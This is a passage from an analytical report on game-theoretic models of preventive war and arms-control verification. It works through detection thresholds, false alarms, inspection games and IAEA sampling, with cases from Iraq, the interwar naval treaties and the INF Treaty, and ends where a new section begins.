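where δ is again the weight each state gives to next year, and S is now a gain that recurs every year. With δ at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, d* rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The more patient B is, the closer the threshold comes to certainty.

This reverses a familiar argument about cooperation, in which patient partners keep their promises because they value the future. Here, valuing the future makes it worth cheating to get the weapon. Patience also makes A more willing to attack. Suppose an attack stops B from trying again for three years, and d is 0.5. B then arms only about 3 per cent of the time, but a successful weapon would hurt A for so long that A attacks in about 96 per cent of cases. Around 97 per cent of those wars are mistaken.

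Preventive wars are much rarer than that, so either few real rivalries resemble this example or states have found other ways out of it. One way is for A to reward B for complying. Debs and Monteiro look for arrangements in which A gives B more than B's value for war every year, and both states return to the behaviour just described after any visible breach. The reward gives B something to lose if A catches it cheating and attacks.

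To keep B from arming, the yearly payment above its value for war must be at least

[(1 − d)S − (1 − δ)k]/[d + (1 − d)δ]

At d = 0.9 this comes to about 3.6. A will pay only if paying is better than fighting, so the longer an attack would set B back, the less A will pay. If an attack sets B back three years, A will pay up to about 5.2, so a deal is possible. If it sets B back nine years, A will pay no more than about 2.8, and there is no deal. Allowing for payments, the detection probability needed for peace is about 0.87 in the three-year case and 0.92 in the nine-year case, both lower than 0.98.

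Spaniel's point about the cost of arming also applies here. In the nine-year case, doubling k to 18 lowers the payment B needs to about 2.7, just within what A will offer. B is then better off than when the weapon was cheaper, because it receives a yearly payment instead of facing a probable war. If the weapon became far more expensive, B could no longer threaten to build it and A would pay nothing. So a state may gain, up to a point, from inspections that make its own cheating harder, and might invite them for that reason.

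Spaniel is more optimistic about payments than Debs and Monteiro. He argues that A can easily buy B off if it wants to, by offering roughly what B would receive once armed, minus what B saves by not building. This works even if A cannot detect building at all, because B has nothing more to gain from the weapon. Debs and Monteiro find that deals can fail even between very patient states. In their model, when war is too costly to be a threat, a deal between patient states holds only if the weapon costs B at least 2 − d times the yearly shift in power. With a shift of 50, the minimum is 50 even under perfect detection, far above the weapon's cost of 9 in the example.

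Much of this disagreement seems to come from timing. In Debs and Monteiro's game, B decides whether to arm before it sees A's offer. If A withholds a payment, B can start building only the following year, and the weapon takes another year, so A saves two payments before B has the weapon. In Spaniel's game, B decides after it sees the offer. Payments made in advance, or in small instalments, would bring a real agreement closer to his version.

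Debs and Monteiro also suggest, in their reply to him, that A's fear of missing a future programme might be enough to cause a war even if A knew that B had no programme now. Their formal game does not quite support this. If A were sure that B was not arming this year, it would do better to stay at peace for another year and keep the option of attacking next year. The fear justifies an immediate attack only if attacking is about to become impossible or much harder.

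### When attack becomes credible only later

The opposite change, in which A cannot credibly attack now but will be able to later, can give B a reason to break an agreement. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, argues that states can reach a settlement if preventive war is never an option, because B's ability to arm gives A a lasting reason to make concessions. But if A will recover its ability to attack, B knows that the concessions will stop once B can no longer threaten to build, so it must arm before then or lose them.

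Suppose B's weapon would raise its share from 40 to 90 a year for good, starting next year. At a δ of 0.9, that is worth 450 to B today, and A would lose the same amount. A has just fought a long war and another would cost it 500, so it would rather accept the weapon than attack. By next year the cost of war will be back to 20, and A's monitoring will be good enough to deter B. If B waits, it can expect only 40 a year from then on. B would give up 450 by waiting, and A can add at most 60 to B's share this year to make up for it. A could promise to make up the rest later, but by then it would have no reason to keep that promise.

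This is the commitment problem from the beginning of the report with the roles reversed, since the state that cannot keep its promise is now the one that wants to prevent the weapon. Better monitoring does not solve it, because if B expects A's future monitoring to be excellent, B has even more reason to arm before that monitoring and the threat behind it are in place.

Spaniel applies the argument to the Soviet Union, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. After the Second World War, the American public and government were too exhausted for a threat of preventive war to be credible, but Soviet leaders had reason to worry that the exhaustion would not last. The case fits the theory but is a weak test, because Stalin had strong reasons to want the bomb whether or not he expected the Americans to become willing to fight again.

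## When inspections make an attack easier

Inspections can also give A information that would help it attack. B may be willing to prove that it is complying, but that means letting A's inspectors into laboratories, bases and ministries, and A cannot credibly promise to use what they learn only to judge compliance. If the inspectors learn where B's air defences are weak, A may find attacking more attractive than it did before.

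Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think the usual explanation for the shortage of arms agreements, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete. A state that is not arming could show this by admitting inspectors, so there must be some reason it refuses. In their model, B chooses whether to allow monitoring, which can affect both what A knows and what A would gain from an attack, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's game monitoring affects only what A knows.

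### How much detection a deal needs

The model divides time into many short periods, each with a prize worth 1 to share. In every period, A either attacks or proposes a division. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the proposal, and can then secretly try to arm. If the attempt fails, A may or may not detect it before the next period, and B can try again. If it succeeds, A finds out immediately, because B wants A to know that it is stronger. There are no false alarms. An "attack" can be any costly response that preserves A's power, including sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.

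Without an agreement, B keeps trying to arm. It stays closed to monitoring because openness could only help A in a war, not to hide the programme, which A already expects.

Under an agreement, B stops trying to arm and A gives it more than it could get by fighting. If A catches B cheating, the extra payments end and both sides go back to what they would have done without an agreement. In the simplest version B remains closed, and A relies on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. This agreement can hold if

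δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]P ≥ δλG − k

where

- δ is, as before, the weight on the next period;
- λ is the chance that a single attempt to arm succeeds;
- τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt before the next period;
- k is the cost of one attempt;
- P is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from the agreement compared with having none;
- G is how much better off B is with the weapon than if A catches it and ends the agreement.

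The right side is what B can expect to gain from one attempt, after paying for it. The left side is what B can expect to lose, if A has been giving it the whole surplus. B loses its payments whether A detects the attempt or the attempt succeeds, since A then knows about it too. Solving for the lowest sufficient detection probability per period gives

τ = [λ(G − P) − k/δ] / [(1 − λ)P]

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ and k are both 0.1, P is 2 and G is 5. The lowest sufficient τ is then 0.195/1.8, or about 11 per cent.

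That sounds low, but B would need ten attempts on average to succeed, so A gets several chances to catch it. In each period a persistent cheater succeeds with probability 0.1, while A catches it after a failed attempt with probability 0.9 × 0.108, or about 0.097. The two are almost equal, so A catches the cheater before it succeeds about 49 per cent of the time. This figure is d, the probability of detection in time, and the condition can be rearranged as a threshold for it:

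d* = 1 − P/[G − k/(δλ)]

The bracketed term is B's gain from the weapon minus roughly the cost of trying until an attempt succeeds. In the example, it is about 3.95. B gets this only if it escapes detection, but it gives up the surplus of 2 whether or not it is detected.

The payments keep the threshold so low. If there were almost no surplus to share, d* would be close to 1. At a τ of 11 per cent, A must hand over the entire surplus and gains nothing from the agreement itself. At 30 per cent, B needs only about 1.1 of the surplus, and A can keep the remaining 0.9.

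The requirement rises with G and λ. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect an agreement to need closer monitoring when the state already has nuclear expertise, because it could finish a weapon sooner than a beginner could.

### A floor and a ceiling

If satellites and spies do not detect enough, B can make up for it by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors may also see things that would help A in a war.

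Suppose war today is worth 15 to A and 3 to B, while permanent peace is worth 20 in total (1 per period, with a discount factor of 0.95). War therefore destroys 2, which is P. The weapon would raise B's value for war from 3 to 8, so G is 5 as before. Without an agreement A attacks, because the 15 it expects from war is slightly more than the most it could expect from letting B arm in peace, about 14.8.

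Now suppose A can detect nothing without B's help, and each 10 percentage points of τ that B allows lowers B's value for war by 0.5 and raises A's by the same amount. A then has to keep more of the total, or it would rather attack, so less is left to reward B. The lowest sufficient τ rises from 11 to 15 per cent.

The highest safe level of τ is 32 per cent. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 3.4 to it, so the agreement has to give B at least that much. That leaves at most 16.6 for A. When τ is above 32 per cent, attacking an open B is worth more than 16.6 to A, so A would break the agreement.

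Waiting is therefore stable only if τ is between 15 and 32 per cent, which puts d between about 57 and 74 per cent. Inspections thorough enough to catch nine cheaters in ten would destroy the agreement. The simple rule for A's choice does not allow for this, because it treats the value of attacking, W, as fixed. If access raises W as well as d, better detection can lead A to attack.

| Shift in war values per 10 points of τ | Lowest sufficient τ | Highest safe τ | Agreement possible? |
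|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | none | yes |
| 0.5 | 15% | 32% | yes |
| 0.8 | 19% | 20% | barely |
| 1 | 24% | 16% | no |

In the last row the floor is above the ceiling, so any access that would reassure A about B's compliance would also make attacking B more attractive than keeping the agreement. B should expect this and refuse, so in practice the result will usually be a rejected inspection. A must then attack or let B arm, and with these numbers it attacks for certain, rather than with some probability as in Debs and Monteiro's game.

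The first row illustrates the paper's result that if openness does not affect how either side would fare in a war, some level of monitoring short of certainty always supports an agreement, however decisive the weapon. Coe and Vaynman thereby qualify Debs and Monteiro's finding that such wars need uncertainty about B's arming. The uncertainty leads to war only if A cannot commit not to exploit the access it would gain from B's openness, because otherwise B could remove the uncertainty by opening up.

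The word "always" depends on the assumption that periods are short enough that B is unlikely to finish the weapon before A can react. If λ were above about 0.42 in the example, even a τ of 100 per cent would not be enough, because B would too often succeed on its first attempt.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors need to see and what else is nearby. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material, so verifying a ban on making nuclear explosive material requires visits to a limited number of sites. Verifying a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran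 had reportedly tested explosives. A data centre that did both commercial and military AI work would raise a similar difficulty.

### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The resolution had most of the elements of an agreement in the model. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq bore the burden of proof and had to declare its programmes and accept monitoring. The resolution linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament, and the Council could turn to force if Iraq did not comply.

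After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons left, although it planned to resume work once sanctions ended. Verified disarmament would have been better for both Iraq and the United States than the war.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, monitoring of Iraq was so weak that finding nothing could hardly reduce American suspicion. Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon before 1991 and still had its scientists. American intelligence had missed much of that programme, and Iraq kept most of its biological weapons work secret until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002, American analysts thought Iraq so good at concealment that they were not surprised to have no direct evidence.

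The ceiling was low because the United States was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also had good reason to question the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

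Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. This is the best evidence for the theory, but it does not fully separate the two possible motives, because Iraq would also have blocked the same palaces and office if it had been hiding weapons. Iraq did have things to hide until the mid-1990s, so the security motive is more convincing for the later refusals, when there was little left to find.

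Debs and Monteiro see the 2003 war as a case of their own model. They argue that Washington mainly wanted to stop Iraq from getting the nuclear weapon it was suspected of seeking. After its easy victory in 1991, Washington expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to be a far smaller burden than deterring or removing a nuclear-armed Saddam. The attacks of September 2001 added the fear that Iraq would give a weapon to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe as a certainty. In the simple rule, this means setting q at 1, as a government that assumes the worst would. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors after nearly four years without them, but their findings were ambiguous, and Washington wanted indisputable proof.

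The same reasoning can explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's conventional forces could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because American options against the country were already limited.

Debs and Monteiro do not think inspections could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did settle the question, and at modest cost. But by then Saddam's government had fallen. The group's success shows that unlimited access can be enough to establish the facts, but it gives little evidence of whether Saddam could have granted such access and stayed in power.

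The political scientist David Lake puts more weight on cognitive bias and self-delusion. In his account, American leaders ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes, and Saddam misjudged American resolve. Some of Coe and Vaynman's own evidence supports him. They find that senior American officials were largely unaware of how dangerous inspections were to Saddam, and took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. In their model, A knows how dangerous openness would be to B, so it would not draw that conclusion from a refusal. The trade-off can therefore explain why Iraq refused inspections, but not why American officials misread its refusals.

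Iraq may also have seen too little reward for complying. Its leaders seem to have concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. If so, they had nothing to lose by cheating, and even harmless inspections might not have produced an agreement. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Coe and Vaynman's claim that the two countries would have avoided war without the trade-off.

### Warships, satellites and missiles

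Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties made in Washington and London, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Big warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report them long before they were finished. The British Admiralty considered inspections unnecessary for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Small violations of the tonnage limits could escape notice, but governments did not think they mattered much. The powers could therefore reach the minimum probability of detection they needed with their own monitoring, without letting foreign inspectors into their shipyards.

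Aircraft were harder to limit because factories making civilian planes could switch to bombers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general difficulty states face in limiting a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Armies were hard to limit because conscription let a country expand its forces quickly. Inspections could have helped with both. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the supervision had worked.

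Britain would not accept similar inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to reveal what he called the "bareness of the cupboard". This case does not fit the model perfectly, because part of the worry was that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The American objection fits better, since officials in Washington feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

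During the Cold War, satellites made some inspections unnecessary. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, bombers and missile defences on each side, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want inspectors in their own factories either. SALT I, the strategic arms agreement of 1972, set somewhat similar limits without inspectors. By then, satellites could observe missile launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to the satellites, but they acknowledge that the earlier freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow another reason to reject it.

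The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States asked for the right to inspect any missile-related facility at any time. Some in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. Soviet leaders objected, and the Americans eventually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors learning about their stealth technology and radar.

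The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from the outside. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing the technical details of the SS-25. A device like this raises τ while adding little to A's value for war, so it moves the case up the table, away from the row where no agreement is possible.

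Soviet views of the danger changed too, although the military secrets at stake were much the same. Political leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspections to hide disorganisation and waste, and at one point Moscow offered more access than Washington would accept. In the model, both sides know how severe the trade-off is, but the Soviet assessment of it in 1986 depended on whether the politicians or the generals won the argument.

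A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether B was complying would avoid the trade-off in principle. But B would have to trust it to keep A's spies out, and the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq.

### Other reasons why agreements fail

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending was due to the trade-off. The documents can show that officials at the time gave the dangers of inspection as a reason to refuse it. Outcomes also differed in the direction the theory predicts, both between warships and aircraft and between the two rounds of INF talks.

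τ cannot be estimated from the cases, nor can the amount that access would have helped an attacker. Historians judge whether a trade-off was "severe" or "mild" already knowing whether the talks succeeded. Public negotiating positions are also poor evidence. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse them.

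An older explanation is domestic politics, especially opposition from American hawks who thought no agreement could be verified well enough. Coe and Vaynman answer that if inspections were harmless, the two governments could have adopted whatever level of inspection satisfied the hawks. This is a good answer to politicians who objected to weak verification, but it does not address those who opposed any limit on their own side's weapons and used verification as an argument against limits.

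In her later work, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside a state can make an agreement more likely, because its rivals become less sure of its intentions. If A is 90 per cent sure that B has a strong incentive to cheat, it will probably not try for a deal. If a change of leaders in B reduces this to 50 per cent, A may take the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. During the INF talks, American officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while advisers in Moscow studied Ronald Reagan's political troubles at home. In the simple rule, the upheaval changed q, while the new inspection methods changed the trade-off. Since both changed between the two rounds of talks, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

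A broader objection is that some rivals do not want the stability that arms control offers. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, says this of China and Russia and concludes that their aims are too far from those of the United States for meaningful agreements. But opposed aims alone do not rule out such agreements. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A and B each want as much of the prize as they can get, and they can still gain by avoiding the cost of competition. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* looks beyond the American–Russian relationship and finds that agreements are possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. States may even sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time, and gives the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as an example.

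Trachtenberg's objection is stronger if the two governments disagree about who would win an arms race. Each may then demand more than the other will give, and better inspections of existing weapons would not necessarily settle that disagreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it, and expresses doubt that they are now.

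## False alarms, missed violations and how a detection probability is measured

In the models so far, including Coe and Vaynman's, A can miss a violation but never sees one that did not happen. Real monitoring makes both kinds of mistake. An earthquake can look like an underground nuclear test, and a clerk's error at a nuclear plant can look like stolen plutonium. Describing a monitoring system therefore requires both d and the false alarm probability, f, which is the chance that A receives an alarm when B is complying.

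### What an alarm proves

Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is cheating. Its monitoring catches 80 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the results would on average be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cheats | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| B complies | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 alarms, 80 are real, so an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 10 to 64 per cent. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 20/875, or about 2 per cent.

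O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely it is if B has cheated than if B has complied. Here an alarm is 80/5 = 16 times as likely if B has cheated. Multiplying the original odds of cheating, 1 to 9, by 16 gives 16 to 9, which is again a probability of 64 per cent.

The same alarm would raise one official's estimate from 1 per cent to only 14 per cent, and another's from 50 per cent to 94 per cent. Two groups can therefore disagree about the same evidence and both be rational. In 1987 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of twelve violations or likely violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association answered each charge. O'Neill finds that six of the disputes were mainly about facts, such as whether a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk was evidence of a biological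 weapons plant.

### How a sensitive system can lead to war

In the main example of the simple rule, attacking was better than waiting once A's suspicion passed one third, or one half if A placed a lower value on attacking an innocent B. An alarm raises A's suspicion above both levels. If A attacks after every alarm, 45 of its 125 attacks will be against a state that kept the agreement.

A might try to catch more cheaters by telling its analysts to report weaker evidence. If this raises d to 95 per cent and f to 30 per cent, A catches 15 more cheaters in every 1,000 cases but receives 270 false alarms instead of 45. An alarm then means only a 26 per cent chance of cheating, so A should not attack on that evidence alone, but its leaders might still treat an alarm as proof.

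False alarms also accumulate over repeated inspections. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that, for inspections repeated over a long period, average run lengths can replace the two error probabilities under certain assumptions. A run length is the average time until an alarm, calculated once for when the other side complies and once for when it cheats. If f is 5 per cent, a compliant B can expect a false alarm about once every 20 inspections, or every 20 months if inspections are monthly.

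False alarms also affect whether B cheats. In the two-period example based on Debs and Monteiro's game, B never armed once d reached 0.8, and there was no war. With d at 0.9 and f at 0.05, if B never armed, A would know that every alarm was false and would ignore it. B could then arm safely, so in equilibrium B arms some of the time.

As before, A is indifferent between attacking and waiting when it believes there is a 44 per cent chance that B has armed. An alarm raises A's estimate to that level if B arms about 4 per cent of the time. To keep B from arming more often, A has to attack after 89 per cent of alarms. War follows in about 8 per cent of all cases, and in 56 per cent of those wars B had not armed.

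Reducing f to 1 per cent lowers the probability of war to under 2 per cent, but the share of mistaken wars stays at 56 per cent. B cheats less often because alarms are more reliable, and this offsets the effect of fewer false alarms on that share.

### Checking again before responding

A can reduce the number of mistaken attacks by inspecting a second time before it responds. If the second inspection has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first one's, then in the same 1,000 cases, 64 of the 80 cheaters that set off the first alarm also set off the second. Only about two of the 45 compliant states that set off the first alarm do. Two alarms therefore mean a 97 per cent chance that B has cheated. If the second inspection finds nothing, the probability falls to 27 per cent, and A should wait.

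Responding only to two alarms lowers the detection probability. A then catches only 64 per cent of cheaters, which is too few to deter B in the two-period example. If each inspection has a d of 0.9, A catches 81 per cent, just above the 80 per cent needed, and the second inspection cuts the probability of war from 8 per cent to less than half of 1 per cent.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If an unusual but legal building set off the first alarm, photographing it again from the same satellite will probably set off the second. A second inspection works better if it uses a different method. O'Neill's example is a treaty that lets inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever seismic instruments have recorded a suspected nuclear test. Drilling would remove nearly all the false alarms, though the combined system might still miss some explosions. A second inspection also takes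 time, which A may not have, and B may use the delay to remove evidence.

### Why a more ambiguous system can be better

In the 1980s, American officials wanted verification that would leave little doubt about Soviet compliance. Eugene Rostow, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised to seek provisions that would make ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill argues that this was the wrong aim because verification is meant to deter violations and avoid false accusations, and a system can get better at both while its alarms become harder to interpret.

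O'Neill also criticises rating a system by d alone. In 1979 the American Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detection counted as "high confidence". By that standard, a government could get a perfect score by declaring a violation every time. O'Neill instead proposes a curve that plots the chance of a correct accusation against the chance of a false one for every level of evidence the observer might demand. One system is better than another if it allows more correct accusations and fewer false ones, whatever level of evidence A was demanding before.

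In his main example, A decides whether to accuse B without knowing how much B wants to cheat. It compares two tests:

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if B cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if B complies | 20% | 10% |
| How often B cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that B cheated, after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that B cheated, after no alarm | 50% | 3% |

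The improved test makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, and B cheats much less. But an alarm now leaves A completely unsure whether B has cheated, because A knows that B would rarely risk cheating against such a good test. A should accuse B after every alarm from the original test, but after an alarm from the improved one, accusing and staying silent are equally good.

This depends on B knowing that the test has improved. If A improved its monitoring in secret, B would go on cheating 53 per cent of the time and an alarm would be about 90 per cent reliable. A would have clearer evidence but more violations to deal with.

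A better test can even lead to slightly more cheating. In a second example, the improvement mainly reduces false alarms, so A becomes more cautious about accusing B. Cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, but the chance that A accuses an innocent B falls from 24 to 10 per cent, and both sides prefer the new test.

O'Neill also considers suspected violations that would have been unusually difficult to carry out. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some commentators suspected a South African or Israeli test, while others thought the sea there was too rough for one. The model implies that if cheating is more difficult, B will cheat less and A should demand stronger evidence. This does not settle the 1979 case, because in the model B does not choose how difficult cheating is, whereas a government planning a secret test might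 choose rough water because nobody would expect a test there.

### Inspection games

Unlike ordinary statistical tests, inspection games allow for a party that is trying to fool the tester. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes them as models in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may want to break. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that leads the other party to comply.

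The first such games date from the early 1960s, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the mathematician Melvin Dresher's version, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. Suppose A has one inspection to use over two years and B intends to cheat in one of them. If A always inspects in the same year, B cheats in the other. The best A can do is inspect in the first year with a probability of one half, which gives it an even chance of catching B whichever year B cheats.

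Wittman found that the better the verification technology, the less often a government will use it. For example, suppose A loses 2 units by inspecting and gains 20 by catching a violation, and B prefers to cheat only if its chance of getting caught is below 40 per cent. If each inspection finds a violation half the time, then in equilibrium A inspects 80 per cent of the time and B cheats 20 per cent of the time. If a better instrument finds violations 80 per cent of the time, A inspects only 50 per cent of the time and B cheats 12.5 per cent of the time. Infrequent inspections therefore do not necessarily mean that verification is weak.

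B still cheats some of the time in this example, because if it never did, A would stop inspecting. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, find the same problem in a game where both sides choose at once. None of the game's three equilibria involves certain compliance. In their second game, the inspector announces an inspection strategy in advance and credibly commits to it. If its detection probability is above a certain threshold, the inspector can deter violations completely, and both sides generally do better.

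In the example, A could commit to inspecting 51 per cent of the time with the better instrument. B would then comply, because its chance of getting caught in a violation would be just under 41 per cent. The threshold here is 40 per cent, because an instrument weaker than that would not deter B even if A inspected constantly. Like d* in the two-period example, this threshold concerns B's choice, not A's.

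In what game theorists call inspector leadership, a government commits itself to accuse a rival whenever the evidence passes a fixed level. O'Neill doubts that governments can make this commitment credible when evidence is imperfect. A government would sometimes have to accuse a rival it believed innocent, when it would do better to stay silent and keep the treaty.

His objection is much stronger against a promise to respond than against a promise to inspect. A treaty can fix a schedule of visits and fund an independent inspectorate to carry them out, so A cannot easily save money by cancelling them. A promise to attack after every alarm is harder to believe, and keeping it after a false alarm would be disastrous.

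*Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so their interests partly overlap even if one intends to cheat. A compliant B therefore has reason to announce unusual activity in advance and to help inspectors explain odd results.

### Calculating a detection probability from a sample

When inspectors have a list of sites, they can calculate their chance of finding a violation. Suppose there are 100 sites and they choose 30 at random. If one site is in violation, they have a 30 per cent chance of visiting it. If five are, the chance that all five escape is

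(70/100) × (69/99) × (68/98) × (67/97) × (66/96) ≈ 0.16

so the inspectors have about an 84 per cent chance of visiting at least one. Each fraction is the chance that the next violating site is also among the 70 that nobody visits.

The IAEA calls this the selection probability. The detection probability, d, also depends on the identification probability, the chance that inspectors recognise a violation when they are looking at it. If they recognise 80 per cent of violations, d falls from 30 to 24 per cent for one violating site and from 84 to about 75 per cent for five.

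The agency works in the other direction when it plans inspections. To find how many items to check, it uses the approximation

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the smallest number of items a violator would have to tamper with, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. With 100 items and a goal of 90 per cent, inspectors need to check 37 if at least five are false, but 90 if there may be only one.

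More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of 30 site visits has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent. To keep the chance for the whole round at 5 per cent, f at each site has to be about 0.17 per cent. A figure for f therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to a single check or the whole system.

### The goals of nuclear safeguards

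The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief must empty four to take a significant quantity, and inspectors must check 44 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty.

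The thief could instead take 100 g from each of 80 cans. Almost any sample would then include a can with something missing, but inspectors would have to notice a 5 per cent shortfall. The agency therefore divides its sample between quick checks that find empty containers and more precise measurements that find small losses.

The IAEA's 2001 glossary also set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The normal limit was one month for plutonium separated from used fuel and for highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor. It was three months for either material in used fuel, and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium. Longer limits could apply in a state where the agency had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear activity.

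The agency's target varies, and its 2022 glossary lists common verification levels of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. According to the glossary, the detection probability achieved may be lower, because it also depends on how well the measurements identify false items. The 2001 edition set the false alarm probability at 5 per cent or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as a typical value.

Lowering f can cause inspectors to miss many more violations. A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel handles it in bulk, so its accounts rarely balance exactly, even if nobody has taken anything. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent for such plants. If 800 kg passes through between two stocktakings, the typical error (one standard deviation) is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a test with f at 5 per cent would detect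 the loss of 8 kg only about 26 per cent of the time. With f at 1 per cent, this falls to about 9 per cent. More precise measurements or more frequent stocktaking would raise d without adding false alarms, and cameras and seals give inspectors other ways to notice a theft.

In this system, an alarm leads to a second check before any accusation. Under the 2001 definitions, inspectors first look for an innocent explanation for a discrepancy in the records, and they class it as a possible anomaly if it involves at least one significant quantity.

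### Sites that are not on the list

All these calculations assume that the violation is at a site inspectors know about. A secret plant is not one of the 100 sites, so inspectors would miss it whether they visited 30 of them or all 100. The 84 per cent is a designed probability for known sites only. Similarly, a complete count of declared AI chips would not show whether undeclared ones exist.

For undeclared activity, the agency relies on judgement. In states that have accepted its fuller inspection rules, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can do this only after evaluating all the relevant information it has and finding no sign of undeclared material or activities. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find microscopic particles left by past nuclear work, but they have to know which building to visit. The glossary gives no detection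 probability for the broader conclusion.

The agency's conclusions do not always cover the whole state. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's 2024 conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the material, facilities and other items under safeguards. For China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, it covered nuclear material in selected facilities.

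A government that wants a single value of d still has to estimate its chance of finding a secret site. Suppose it puts this at 20 per cent, against 84 per cent for declared sites. If B were equally likely to use either kind of site, d would be 52 per cent. But B will prefer a secret site if it costs no more, and the relevant figure is then 20 per cent, however good the inspections at declared sites are.

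Inspecting declared sites can still help by raising the cost of cheating, as Spaniel argues. In the two-period example without false alarms, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be just enough to deter B if having to build a separate secret plant raised the cost of the weapon from 9 to 36.

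## Detection in time and the shrinking response window

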